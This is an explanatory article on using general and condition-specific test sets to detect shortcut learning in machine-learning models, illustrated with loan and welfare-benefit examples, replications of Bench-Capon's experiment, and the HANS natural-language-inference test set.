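# Using general and specific test sets to detect right answers for wrong reasons in machine learning

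## What a test score says about a model's reasons

Machine-learning models sometimes give right answers for wrong reasons. A model can pass nearly every test case even though part of the rule that determines the correct answers has no effect on its output. Testers can look for this fault by scoring the model on two test sets, a general one that covers the whole range of the task and a specific one in which the right answer depends on a single condition. A high score on the general set and a much lower score on the specific set is evidence that the model has not learned that condition. This form of the method comes from research on artificial intelligence and law, where the grounds of a decision matter as well as its outcome. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) set it out in general terms. Researchers in language processing and medical imaging independently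 developed similar designs.

### The ordinary test

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as past loan applications with the lender's decisions attached. Its developers divide the examples, usually at random, into training data and a held-out test set. A training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels in the training data. The test set plays no role in training, and the model's accuracy is the share of test cases it answers correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

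Holding cases back guards against memorisation, since a model that has only stored its training examples will do badly on new ones. It also yields an estimate, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the estimate is of. For a model f and n test cases with features xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is 1 − R̂(f), where R̂(f) is the empirical error, the average of ℓ over the test cases. Developers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population that the test cases came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating the empirical error as the expected error: the test cases must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there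 must be enough of them.

All three can hold for a model whose rule is badly incomplete. None of them concerns how the answers depend on the inputs, and the expected error is an average over one population, so rare cases have little effect on it. Because the split is random, features that occur together in the training data occur together about as often in the test data, and a rule that relies on this pairing is right about equally often in both.

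### A loan rule with two conditions

Suppose a lender grants a loan only if the applicant meets two conditions: their income covers the repayments, and they have missed no payment on other debts in the past year. The whole rule is the rationale, which Steging and his co-authors define as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision. Applicants who fail one condition nearly always fail the other. Of 1,000 past applicants, 500 meet both conditions, 490 fail both, 5 fail only the income condition, and 5 fail only the missed-payment condition.

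Suppose a model's answers depend only on income. It is wrong only on the 5 applicants who earn enough but have missed a payment, so its accuracy is 99.5%. It would score about the same on a thousand new applications from the same lender, because the mix of applicants would be similar. A general test set is a collection like this, which covers the whole range of the task in roughly the same proportions as the training data.

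A tester can examine the payment condition with a specific test set of 100 applicants who all earn enough, half of whom have missed a payment. The right answer then depends only on the payment record. The income-only model grants all 100 loans and is right about 50 of them, the same score as a model that grants every loan. The gap, meaning the general score minus the specific score, is 49.5 percentage points. A second specific set can test the income condition with 100 applicants who have all kept up their payments, half of whom earn too little.

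| What the model's answers depend on | General test set | Specific set for payments | Specific set for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and payments (the lender's rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Income only | 99.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Payments only | 99.5% | 100% | 50% |

On the general test set, the lender's rule scores half a point higher than the two incomplete rules, and a few clerical errors in the labels could erase that gap. The incomplete rules score the same as each other. Both are shortcuts, which are decision rules that give right answers on the usual data but fail where they differ from the intended rule. A model has a sound rationale to the extent that its answers follow the intended rule in every relevant case, including the 1% of applicants who fail only one condition.

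### What "reason" means here

A "reason" here is a pattern in how a model's answers change with its inputs. For example, we could add a missed payment to the clean record of an applicant with enough income and change nothing else. If the model's answer stays the same for her and for similar applicants, the payment record is not one of its reasons. A spreadsheet formula can have reasons in this sense, so the term doesn't imply inner thought.

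Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same notion, treating every trained network as a decision rule that relates input to output. They also warn against reading too much into good performance. In one of their examples, which rests on a colleague's recollection, rats that seemed to run a maze by telling fine shades of colour apart were actually smelling the paint. The apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that machine learning researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result well enough.

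This is a thin notion of a model's reasons. By this standard, a lookup table that listed every possible applicant with the lender's decision would have a sound rationale, though nobody would call it reasoning. Two models that work quite differently inside would have the same reasons if they gave the same answers to every case. The notion still covers much of what matters to a lender or a court, including whether an applicant with a missed payment gets the loan.

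### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy experiment to show how a shortcut arises. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between object and position. It had learned to classify by position. Nothing in the training pictures showed that this was the wrong rule, because at least three rules fitted them: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position.

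In their general account, decision rules fall into nested groups. Of all possible rules, only some give right answers on the training data. Some of those overfit, meaning they fail on new cases from the same distribution. The rules that pass the ordinary held-out test still include both shortcuts and the intended rule. No amount of further testing on the same distribution will tell these apart, but tests on data from a different distribution can, because the shortcuts fail there and the intended rule still works.

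A model is likely to learn a shortcut when two conditions hold. First, the data contains a coincidence that predicts the label. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, for example, grass is a good predictor of "cow". Second, the training method lets the model rely on any features that separate the labels, whether or not they are part of what defines the object. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, since a bigger collection made in the same way usually contains the same coincidences.

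People, not the data, determine which rule is intended. A lender's rule or a statute already has its conditions written down, but nobody can write down in the same way what makes something a picture of a cow. Geirhos and colleagues concede that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise. This is one reason why condition-by-condition testing developed around law.

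A specific test set is an out-of-distribution test that changes little about the data. Any of the hundred loan applicants above could have turned up in the lender's files, but applicants with enough income and a missed payment make up half of the specific set and only 0.5% of the general one. (Other specific sets start from a suspected shortcut and collect cases where it gives the wrong answer, such as cows on a beach.) Many out-of-distribution tests change much more, for instance by blurring every image or replacing photographs with cartoons. Geirhos and colleagues also say a good test should be hard for most current models. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to drive research, but a lender has good reason to run the payment test even if every model passes it.

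The pattern described in 2020 persists, at least in text classifiers of modest size. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which published models routinely score above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. All the real articles came from a single news agency, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fakes. A classifier given only each article's topic label scored a perfect 1.000 because real and fake articles shared no topic labels. After Verma removed the topic labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, a simple model based on word frequencies still scored 0.981, apparently because of differences in house style.

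Verma's explanation is that each article carries two kinds of information: signs of who published it and content that bears on whether it is true. A model trained only to minimise errors uses whichever is easier to extract. On an independently built set of fact-checked political claims, Verma's models ranked true and false items barely better than chance. These claims are short statements rather than articles, so the change of format may explain some of the drop. More capacity did not help. A small pretrained language model beat the word-frequency model on the original collection, but its score fell more than twice as far when the topics changed.

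In the Urdu fake-news corpus examined in *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), article length was an even cruder shortcut. Fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A multilingual language model trained on four fifths of the corpus scored 0.929 on the remaining fifth, where length distinguished fake from real articles just as reliably. Haroon then ran the model on a second Urdu corpus, in which fake and real articles both average 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although half were real.

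Held-out scores can also lead developers to choose the faulty model. Developers commonly choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on another held-out portion of the data, the validation set. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), this practice produced image classifiers that relied heavily on the shortcut. Their overall validation accuracy was high, but they did consistently poorly on the groups of images where the shortcut didn't help.

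### The three-step procedure

Moving a model to another corpus, as Verma and Haroon did, can reveal that something is wrong without showing what. Haroon's second corpus differed from the first in topic and source as well as in article length, and length is an inference, if a persuasive one. The procedure of Steging and colleagues aims at one element of the rule at a time:

1. Measure the trained model's performance on a general test set, and go on only if it is high enough.
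2. Design specific test sets from expert knowledge of the domain, each aimed at a chosen element of the rationale.
3. Score the model on those sets, and compare its outputs with the ones it should have given.

Steging and colleagues justify the first step as a way to save effort, since a model's rationale is worth examining only if the model is otherwise good enough to use. The performance measure and threshold depend on the application. The step also helps because a model that does badly everywhere will do badly on the specific sets too, and we would learn little about any one condition from its low scores.

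The design step is the one that needs a person, who has to know the rule, choose which conditions to check and produce cases with known answers. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the method does not yet specify how to construct the sets. If a decision requires several conditions at once, each condition needs its own set, because a model that has missed any one of them does not follow the rule. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, a 2023 study of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used a model of the law in which a violation requires five separate issues to hold, so they generated five specific test sets of 5,000 artificial cases each.

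In the scoring step, the individual outputs matter as well as the percentage. The income-only loan model makes 50 errors on the payment set, all of them loans granted to people who had missed a payment. That pattern points to the missing condition much more directly than "50%" does. The tester needs only the model's answers and not access to its internals, so the same sets work for a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial system behind a web interface.

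Steging and colleagues compare their specific sets to unit tests in software development. A unit test runs one component of a program on inputs whose correct outputs the programmer already knows. Both are targeted checks against known answers. But a programmer can call one function by itself, whereas a trained network usually has no separate part that handles missed payments. The tester has to isolate that condition by choosing cases that satisfy every other condition, and a mistake in choosing them can spoil the test without any sign in the score.

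The idea of testing conditions one by one long predates the three-step procedure and goes back to an experiment on a fictional welfare benefit that Trevor Bench-Capon published in 1993. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, recounts that he wanted to know whether a neural network could predict the decisions and, more importantly, whether it would apply the correct rationale.

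## Why a high general score can hide a missing condition

In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. In law, a concept has "open texture" when the rules leave its boundaries unsettled. Some developers of legal software hoped that neural networks could learn such concepts from decided cases, without an expert's analysis. An invented benefit suited the experiment better than a real one because Bench-Capon could compare what a network had learned with rules he had written himself.

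### The welfare-benefit experiment

A claimant has to meet all six conditions in the table below. The last column gives the chance that a person with random details meets each one. Bench-Capon did not publish the ranges he used, so these chances use the ranges Steging and colleagues chose when they rebuilt the experiment, such as ages from 0 to 100 and savings from £0 to £10,000.

| Condition | What it requires | Chance that random details meet it |
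|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | 38% |
| Contributions | Payments in at least four of the last five years | 19% |
| Spouse | Marriage to the patient | 50% |
| Residence | No absence from the UK | 50% |
| Savings | No more than £3,000 | 30% |
| Distance | Hospital within 50 miles for an in-patient, further away for an out-patient | 50% |

The conditions involve 12 features because contributions take up five, age also requires sex, and distance also requires whether the patient stays in the hospital. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features to see whether information irrelevant to the outcome would do any harm.

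A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible, which Steging and colleagues call type A data. For each of the six conditions, the program created 200 of the 1,200 ineligible cases by making the claimant fail that condition and filling in the other features at random. A claimant whom the program made too young will therefore usually fail several other conditions as well. The average ineligible claimant fails 4.1 of the six.

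Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output). On 2,000 new cases from the same program, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. He thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

Bench-Capon then built a test for the age condition. Every claimant in it met the other five conditions, and age ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. A network that had learned the rule would output 0 below pensionable age and 1 from that age on. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at almost every age, even for young children. The network with three layers responded to age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. This network also had the lowest general score. When he varied distance and patient type in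 the same way, all three networks accepted every claimant.

### How few conditions a score of 99% needs

Ineligible claimants often fail more than one condition, which explains the high scores. Suppose that random details meet any given condition half the time, and that a model knows only the spouse condition and treats the other five as met. It correctly refuses the 200 claimants that the program generated to fail the spouse condition. It also refuses about half of the other 1,000 ineligible claimants, because they happen to fail that condition too. The model therefore correctly refuses about 700 of the 1,200 ineligible claimants, or 58.3%, while knowing only one of the six conditions.

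The same reasoning gives a formula. An ineligible claimant gets through only if the program aimed the case at a condition the model does not know and the claimant's random details meet every condition it does know. For a model that knows k of n conditions, each met by accident with chance q, the share of ineligible claimants that it wrongly accepts is

(1 − k/n) × qᵏ.

With six conditions and q = 1/2, this share shrinks quickly. For four known conditions, it is 1/3 × 1/16 = 1/48, or 25 of the 1,200 ineligible claimants.

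| Conditions known | Ineligible claimants correctly refused | Overall score on type A data | Overall score if ineligible claimants fail only one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bench-Capon calculated the share of correct refusals for a network that had learned one to four conditions. For four conditions, he put the overall score at 98.95%, very close to what his networks had achieved, so he concluded that they had learned four conditions and were guessing that claimants met the other two. He checked this with test cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition, which Steging and colleagues call type B data. On this data, a model cannot correctly refuse a claimant for the wrong reason, so each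 missing condition lowers the score by a twelfth. The three networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

These scores are well below the 83.3% that a model with four sound conditions should reach, which suggests that the networks knew less than Bench-Capon supposed. The value of 1/2 for q obscured this. Only 6 of the 32 possible five-year payment records contain four or more payments, and only about three claimants in ten have savings below the limit, so these two conditions catch far more than half of the ineligible claimants. Neither Bench-Capon nor Steging and colleagues recalculated the scores with the actual chances, but it takes only one change to the formula: the product of the chances for the known conditions replaces qᵏ. For a model that ignores age and distance, the product is

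6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 ≈ 0.014.

Such a model wrongly accepts a third of 1.4% of the ineligible claimants, or 0.47%, so it scores about 99.77% overall on type A data. It still scores 83.3% on type B data, because the chances play no part there. The 1993 networks scored lower on both. On type A data they made three to five times as many errors as this model would, assuming that Bench-Capon's ranges resembled the reconstructed ones. A model can score 99% having learned even less than he calculated. One that applied only the contribution and savings conditions would score 98.1% on type A data.

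In *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Steging, Rijsbosch rebuilt the experiment and gave each of the six conditions its own specific test set. Over 100 runs, networks with one hidden layer averaged 98.64% on type A data. On the specific sets, they averaged 85% for residence, 84% for spouse, 79% for savings, 77% for contributions, 59% for age and 51% for distance. The networks had learned none of the six conditions properly and had not learned distance at all.

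This order almost matches the order of difficulty that Steging, Bench-Capon and colleagues gave for the conditions. Residence and spouse are single yes-or-no features. Savings needs a threshold on one number, contributions needs a count over five features, and age needs a threshold that depends on sex. Distance comes last because neither of its features predicts anything alone. Living far from the hospital qualifies the spouse of an out-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an in-patient.

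Other learning methods have missed other conditions in the same data. Steging and colleagues describe HeRo, a rule-learning program from 2003, whose rules were highly accurate but left out contributions entirely. Its accuracy did not show whether the missing condition was contributions or distance. Researchers still use the benefit as a test case. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) added synthetic case descriptions to the data to evaluate a system that gives rules for its predictions.

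### Training on single failures, and the 2021 replication

Bench-Capon also trained new networks on type B data, in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the type A test, the same as before, but its type B score rose from 72.25% to 97.91%. The network with two hidden layers scored 99.00% on type A and 98.08% on type B.

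The plots improved too. The output now switched from refusal to acceptance at about age 45 for women and 50 for men, fifteen years too early for both but with the correct five-year difference. For distance, it switched at around 40 miles instead of 50. Two networks therefore followed very different rules despite having the same general score to two decimal places.

The networks and training sets used in 1993 were small by later standards, which might have explained the result. Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with current software, first with 2,400 training cases and then with 50,000. They kept the sizes of the three networks and added two specific test sets of 40,000 cases each, one for age and one for distance. The table gives the networks' mean accuracies over 50 runs, in per cent.

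| Training data | Hidden layers | Type A test | Type B test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | 1 | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| | 2 | 98.87 | 72.56 | 53.19 | 50.06 |
| | 3 | 98.92 | 70.97 | 50.45 | 50.03 |
| Type B, 2,400 cases | 1 | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| | 2 | 95.50 | 89.40 | 85.62 | 83.09 |
| | 3 | 93.95 | 86.34 | 83.81 | 74.57 |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | 1 | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
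| | 2 | 99.79 | 83.49 | 65.04 | 66.50 |
| | 3 | 99.78 | 82.89 | 64.45 | 64.20 |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | 1 | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |
| | 2 | 99.28 | 98.06 | 97.75 | 96.53 |
| | 3 | 98.95 | 97.50 | 96.72 | 95.73 |

After training on 2,400 type A cases, the networks did no better on distance than a model that accepts everyone, which would score 50%. Such a model would score 42.5% on age, so the networks had learned only a little about age. Training on the same amount of type B data raised the age scores by more than 30 points and the distance scores by 25 to 36. Of the networks trained on type B data, the one with three hidden layers was the least reliable, and its distance score had a standard deviation of 12.8 points between runs.

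In the replication, training on type A gave the higher general score and the worse rationale for every network size and both amounts of data. The difference in general score was about three to five points with 2,400 cases and less than one point with 50,000. Bench-Capon had found that the general score was no guide to the soundness of the rationale. In these results, anyone who used the type A column to choose a network would have chosen the one with the worse rationale every time.

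Networks trained on 50,000 type A cases scored between 81% and 83.5% on type B cases, close to the 83.3% of a model that knows four conditions perfectly and ignores the other two. But the networks had partly learned both age and distance, so some of their errors must have come from the other four conditions. A single score over all six conditions cannot show which ones a network has learned.

### Why more data narrowed the gap without closing it

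Training on about twenty times as much type A data narrowed the gap between the type A and type B scores from roughly 27 points to between 16 and 19. The gap probably didn't close because few of the added cases helped the networks learn anything new about age or distance. A network learns about age mainly from cases in which age is the only failed condition. If it already rejects a claimant because she is not the patient's spouse, training has almost no error left to correct, so the fact that she is also too young has almost no effect.

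With the reconstructed ranges, a type A training set of 2,400 cases contains on average 1.4 claimants who fail only the age condition and 1.1 who fail only the distance condition. A type A set of 50,000 contains about 29 and 22. A type B set of 2,400 contains 200 of each, and a type A set would need about 340,000 cases to include 200 who fail only the age condition. The measured scores fit this account, since networks trained on 2,400 type B cases scored about 85% on the age test, while networks trained on 50,000 type A cases scored 60 to 65%.

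Rijsbosch enlarged the type A training set further, up to 100,000 cases, and the score on type B data reached about 90%. Networks with more units per layer reached about 80% with the original amount of data, while networks with more layers failed to learn the task at all. Removing every noise feature brought the score to around 85%. All of these changes except the extra layers raised the score, but none produced a sound rationale.

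Steging and colleagues showed that even such small networks could learn the age and distance conditions. They used a simpler benefit that had only these two conditions and no noise features. Networks trained on 50,000 type A cases of this benefit scored above 97% on all four tests. With the other four conditions gone, a network could no longer reach a high score without learning the two difficult ones. A model that ignored distance would lose about 9.5 points on type A data for the simpler benefit, but less than 0.05 points for the original one.

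The pattern also appeared in a second benefit that Rijsbosch based loosely on Dutch childcare allowances, with 15 relevant features, 85 noise features and 28,000 training cases. The best network scored 98.57% on the equivalent of type A data, 82.92% when each ineligible parent failed one condition, and 62.85% on the test for the nationality and residence-permit condition. Both benefits are artificial and use data generated by the same method, so the second is better evidence that the effect persists with different eligibility conditions than of how often it occurs in practice.

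### How much of the score depends on one condition

The welfare experiment is an instance of a general relation. Say that a condition decides a case if it is the only condition the case fails, and let s be the share of such cases in the general test set. Then

general accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on all other cases + s × accuracy on the cases that the condition decides.

A model that ignores the condition gets every case in the last group wrong, which lowers its general accuracy by at most s. In the loan example, s was 0.5%, and the income-only model lost only that much.

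In type A data, s is much smaller. By the same calculation as before, the age condition determines the outcome in about 0.06% of cases, so a network that ignored this condition but applied all the others perfectly would score 99.94%. In type B data, each condition determines the outcome in 8.3% of cases, so the same network would score 91.7%.

A larger general test set leaves s unchanged and only makes the estimate more precise. With 2,000 test cases, a score near 99% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is more than three times the effect of ignoring age in type A data.

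Missing several conditions at once can lower the score by more than the sum of the separate losses. On type A data, ignoring age alone lowers it by about 0.06 points and ignoring distance alone by about 0.04, yet ignoring both lowers it by 0.23. The extra loss comes from claimants who are too young and at the wrong distance but meet every other condition. A model rejects these claimants if it has learned either condition, so it wrongly accepts them only when it has learned neither. For a group of missing conditions, s must therefore include every case that fails only conditions in that group.

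### Which type real case files resemble

If real files resemble type B data, ordinary training may produce a fairly sound rationale without anyone planning for it. If they resemble type A data, it probably won't. Bench-Capon thought type B more likely. He reasoned that people are unlikely to claim a benefit unless they have some chance of getting it, so those who fail should narrowly miss one or two conditions. He did not regard this argument as conclusive, since it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

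*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, in which Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied explanation tools to the same networks, by contrast calls type A the most realistic data because its designers control very little of the distribution, as with data that nobody generated. This argument is weak because real applicants' details can be related and unevenly spread even though nobody chose them, and type A data includes ten-year-olds applying for a pensioner's benefit. In their later description of the data, Steging and colleagues conceded that giving each condition an equal share of the failures might not be realistic.

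Bench-Capon's argument about who applies may not favour type B for every condition. Nearly everyone knows that a pensioners' benefit has an age limit. If almost nobody under the limit applies, age decides very few cases, even if most refused claimants fail only one condition. The distance rule is easier to misunderstand and might account for many refusals. A network trained on these files could then learn the distance rule but not the age limit.

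Real files also contain wrong decisions, which neither type of data includes. *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment* (Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen) reports very high error rates in the assessment of routine benefit claims in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. Even if officials got only 1% of decisions wrong, there would be about 17 wrong labels for every case that age decides in type A data.

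An agency with a written rule and complete records can find out which type of data its files resemble by counting, for each condition, the refused claimants who fail only that condition. When nobody knows the conditions, as in the open-textured problems that interested Bench-Capon, developers cannot make this count, so they cannot tell which type of data they have. A general score of 99.25% is compatible with both types.

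## How specific test sets are built

The age and distance tests for the welfare benefit are condition-isolating sets. Each set varies one condition and keeps all the others satisfied, so the score shows whether a model has learned that condition. Testers need a written rule to build such a set. If a task has no written rule, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they may still suspect a particular shortcut and collect cases where it gives the wrong answer. This is a shortcut-breaking set, and it shows whether a model relies on that shortcut.

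One set can do both jobs. The payment set in the loan example isolates the payment condition and also breaks the income-only shortcut.

### Isolating one condition

Suppose a council pays for home insulation if an application meets three conditions:

- **Income:** the household earns less than £30,000 a year, or less than £40,000 if it includes children.
- **Age:** the home dates from before 1980.
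- **Heritage:** if the home dates from before 1900, the owner has the heritage office's approval.

The sets that Steging and colleagues made for the welfare benefit suggest a general recipe:

1. List the conditions and the features that each one uses.
2. Choose a condition to test. For every other condition, draw feature values at random from those that satisfy it.
3. Vary the features of the chosen condition over their full range, in every combination.
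4. Work out the right answer twice, once from the whole rule and once from the chosen condition alone. Repair or discard any case in which the two answers differ.

The draws in step 2 are random because the score should not depend on one kind of applicant. If every household in the age set earned £10,000, the result might not hold for households that earn £25,000. Features that no condition uses, such as the applicant's postcode, should also vary at random. For the council's rule, the recipe gives three sets.

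| Condition tested | Features that vary | How the other conditions stay satisfied | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income from £0 to £69,000, with and without children | All homes date from before 1980, and those from before 1900 have approval | Grant if income is below the household's limit |
| Age | Year from 1850 to 2019 | All incomes are below £30,000, and all homes have approval | Grant if the year is before 1980 |
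| Heritage | Year from 1850 to 1979, with and without approval | All incomes are below £30,000 | Refuse only homes from before 1900 without approval |

A model that ignores the chosen condition but applies the others will award every grant, because these applications meet all the other conditions. Its score is then the base rate, the share of applications that qualify. If every year from 1850 to 2019 appears equally often in the age set, 130 of the 170 years qualify, and the model scores 76%. The tester can lower this to 50% by drawing half of the homes from 1980 or later. Steging and colleagues left their age set slightly unbalanced because they used it only for testing.

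### Conditions that combine or share features

The income condition combines two features, so the set has to cover both. It includes 70 incomes in steps of £1,000, each with and without children, and half of the 140 combinations qualify. A model that applies the £40,000 limit to everyone is wrong only about childless households that earn between £30,000 and £39,000. These are 10 of the 140 combinations, so the model scores 93% without having learned that children matter. The tester can add a narrower set that contains only incomes from £30,000 to £39,000. In that set, eligibility depends only on whether the household has children, and the same model scores 50%.

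The year of construction is a different problem because two conditions use it. In the age set, every home has approval, so the heritage condition holds whatever the year. The heritage set can include only homes built before 1980, because newer homes fail the age condition. Steging and colleagues had the same problem in Dutch tort law, where one feature appears in two conditions, and kept only the cases that satisfied the condition they were not testing. If a tester overlooks a shared feature, step 4 of the recipe will reveal the mistake.

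The recipe assumes that every condition has to hold. Suppose the council also paid for anyone who received a disability benefit, whatever their income. The income set would then have to leave these people out, because their income would not affect the right answer. More generally, the tester has to choose the other features so that changing the condition being tested changes the right answer.

### HANS, a set built around three shortcuts

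In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise implies, or "entails", the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models did this by matching words. They named three shortcuts, or heuristics, and built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect them.

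The models were trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with 392,702 training examples. The last two columns of the table show how many of these examples support each heuristic and how many contradict it.

| Heuristic | What it takes to be entailed | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
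| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for the others. The 261 cases that contradict lexical overlap make up 0.07% of the training examples, which is about the same as the share of type A welfare data in which the age condition determines the outcome. A model that used the heuristic would therefore lose hardly any accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source.

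Even those 261 cases may not stop a model from relying on lexical overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could answer "contradiction" for this pattern and still use lexical overlap everywhere else.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it fails. One template in which a heuristic fails has the premise "The [noun] near the [second noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]". They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. MNLI has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), but HANS merges the last two into "non-entailment" because they were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

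McCoy and colleagues used several controls to rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly to avoid hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject without looking at the premise. Some examples depend on a verb's grammar, such as "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", which doesn't imply that the doctor believed the lawyer. For these, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training data. They also made sure that no lexical overlap example counts as a subsequence or constituent example.

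They then tested four models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN uses a parse tree of each sentence. BERT, the state of the art at the time, is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The table shows their accuracies in per cent.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, heuristic gives the right answer | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
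|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On HANS, the models answered "entailment" almost every time, as the heuristics predict. Each model's overall score, between 50% and 55%, is close to what guessing would give. The separate scores rule out guessing, because a model that guessed would get about half of each group right.

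BERT's slightly better scores came from a few templates. It was right about half the time when the hypothesis was a clause that followed "if" or "unless" in the premise, and so might not be true. It was always wrong when the hypothesis was the sentence's other clause, which might not be true either. It also scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data, which did little to train the model to use this information.

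### Adding the missing examples

To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on all three groups of failing cases, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Decomposable Attention scored only 26% on lexical overlap, as expected of a model without access to word order. Scores on MNLI hardly changed for BERT and ESIM, but fell by about three points for SPINN and six for Decomposable Attention.

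A perfect score after such training could mean that the model has memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those. BERT scored 100% on the subject–object swaps without having trained on any. But it scored 0% on passive sentences whichever of the two passive templates they left out. When the added data contained only passives that did not entail the hypothesis, for example, BERT apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, which was to answer "non-entailment" to every passive.

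BERT also improved on an outside set of sentences with comparatives, a construction HANS does not contain. On the cases where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, which may explain the difference.

### Later language models on HANS

The 2019 models are outdated, but ordinary training on MNLI still produces the same fault in BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three groups of failing cases, and its score on the first group varied widely between training runs.

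Larger models do better, but some still have the problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both models have roughly 70 times as many parameters as the BERT model used in 2019. They scored about 92% on MNLI and over 99% on the HANS cases where the heuristics work, but 39% and 45% on the cases where the heuristics fail, which is still below chance.

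Models can also do the task from a written prompt, without any training on MNLI. The small Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, close to chance, on HANS as a whole in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports accuracies between 73.5% and 100% for GPT-4 on sets for the same three heuristics. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI in Min, Yang and Wein's *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025). The prompted GPT models are much larger than the ones Gao and colleagues trained, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from avoiding MNLI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

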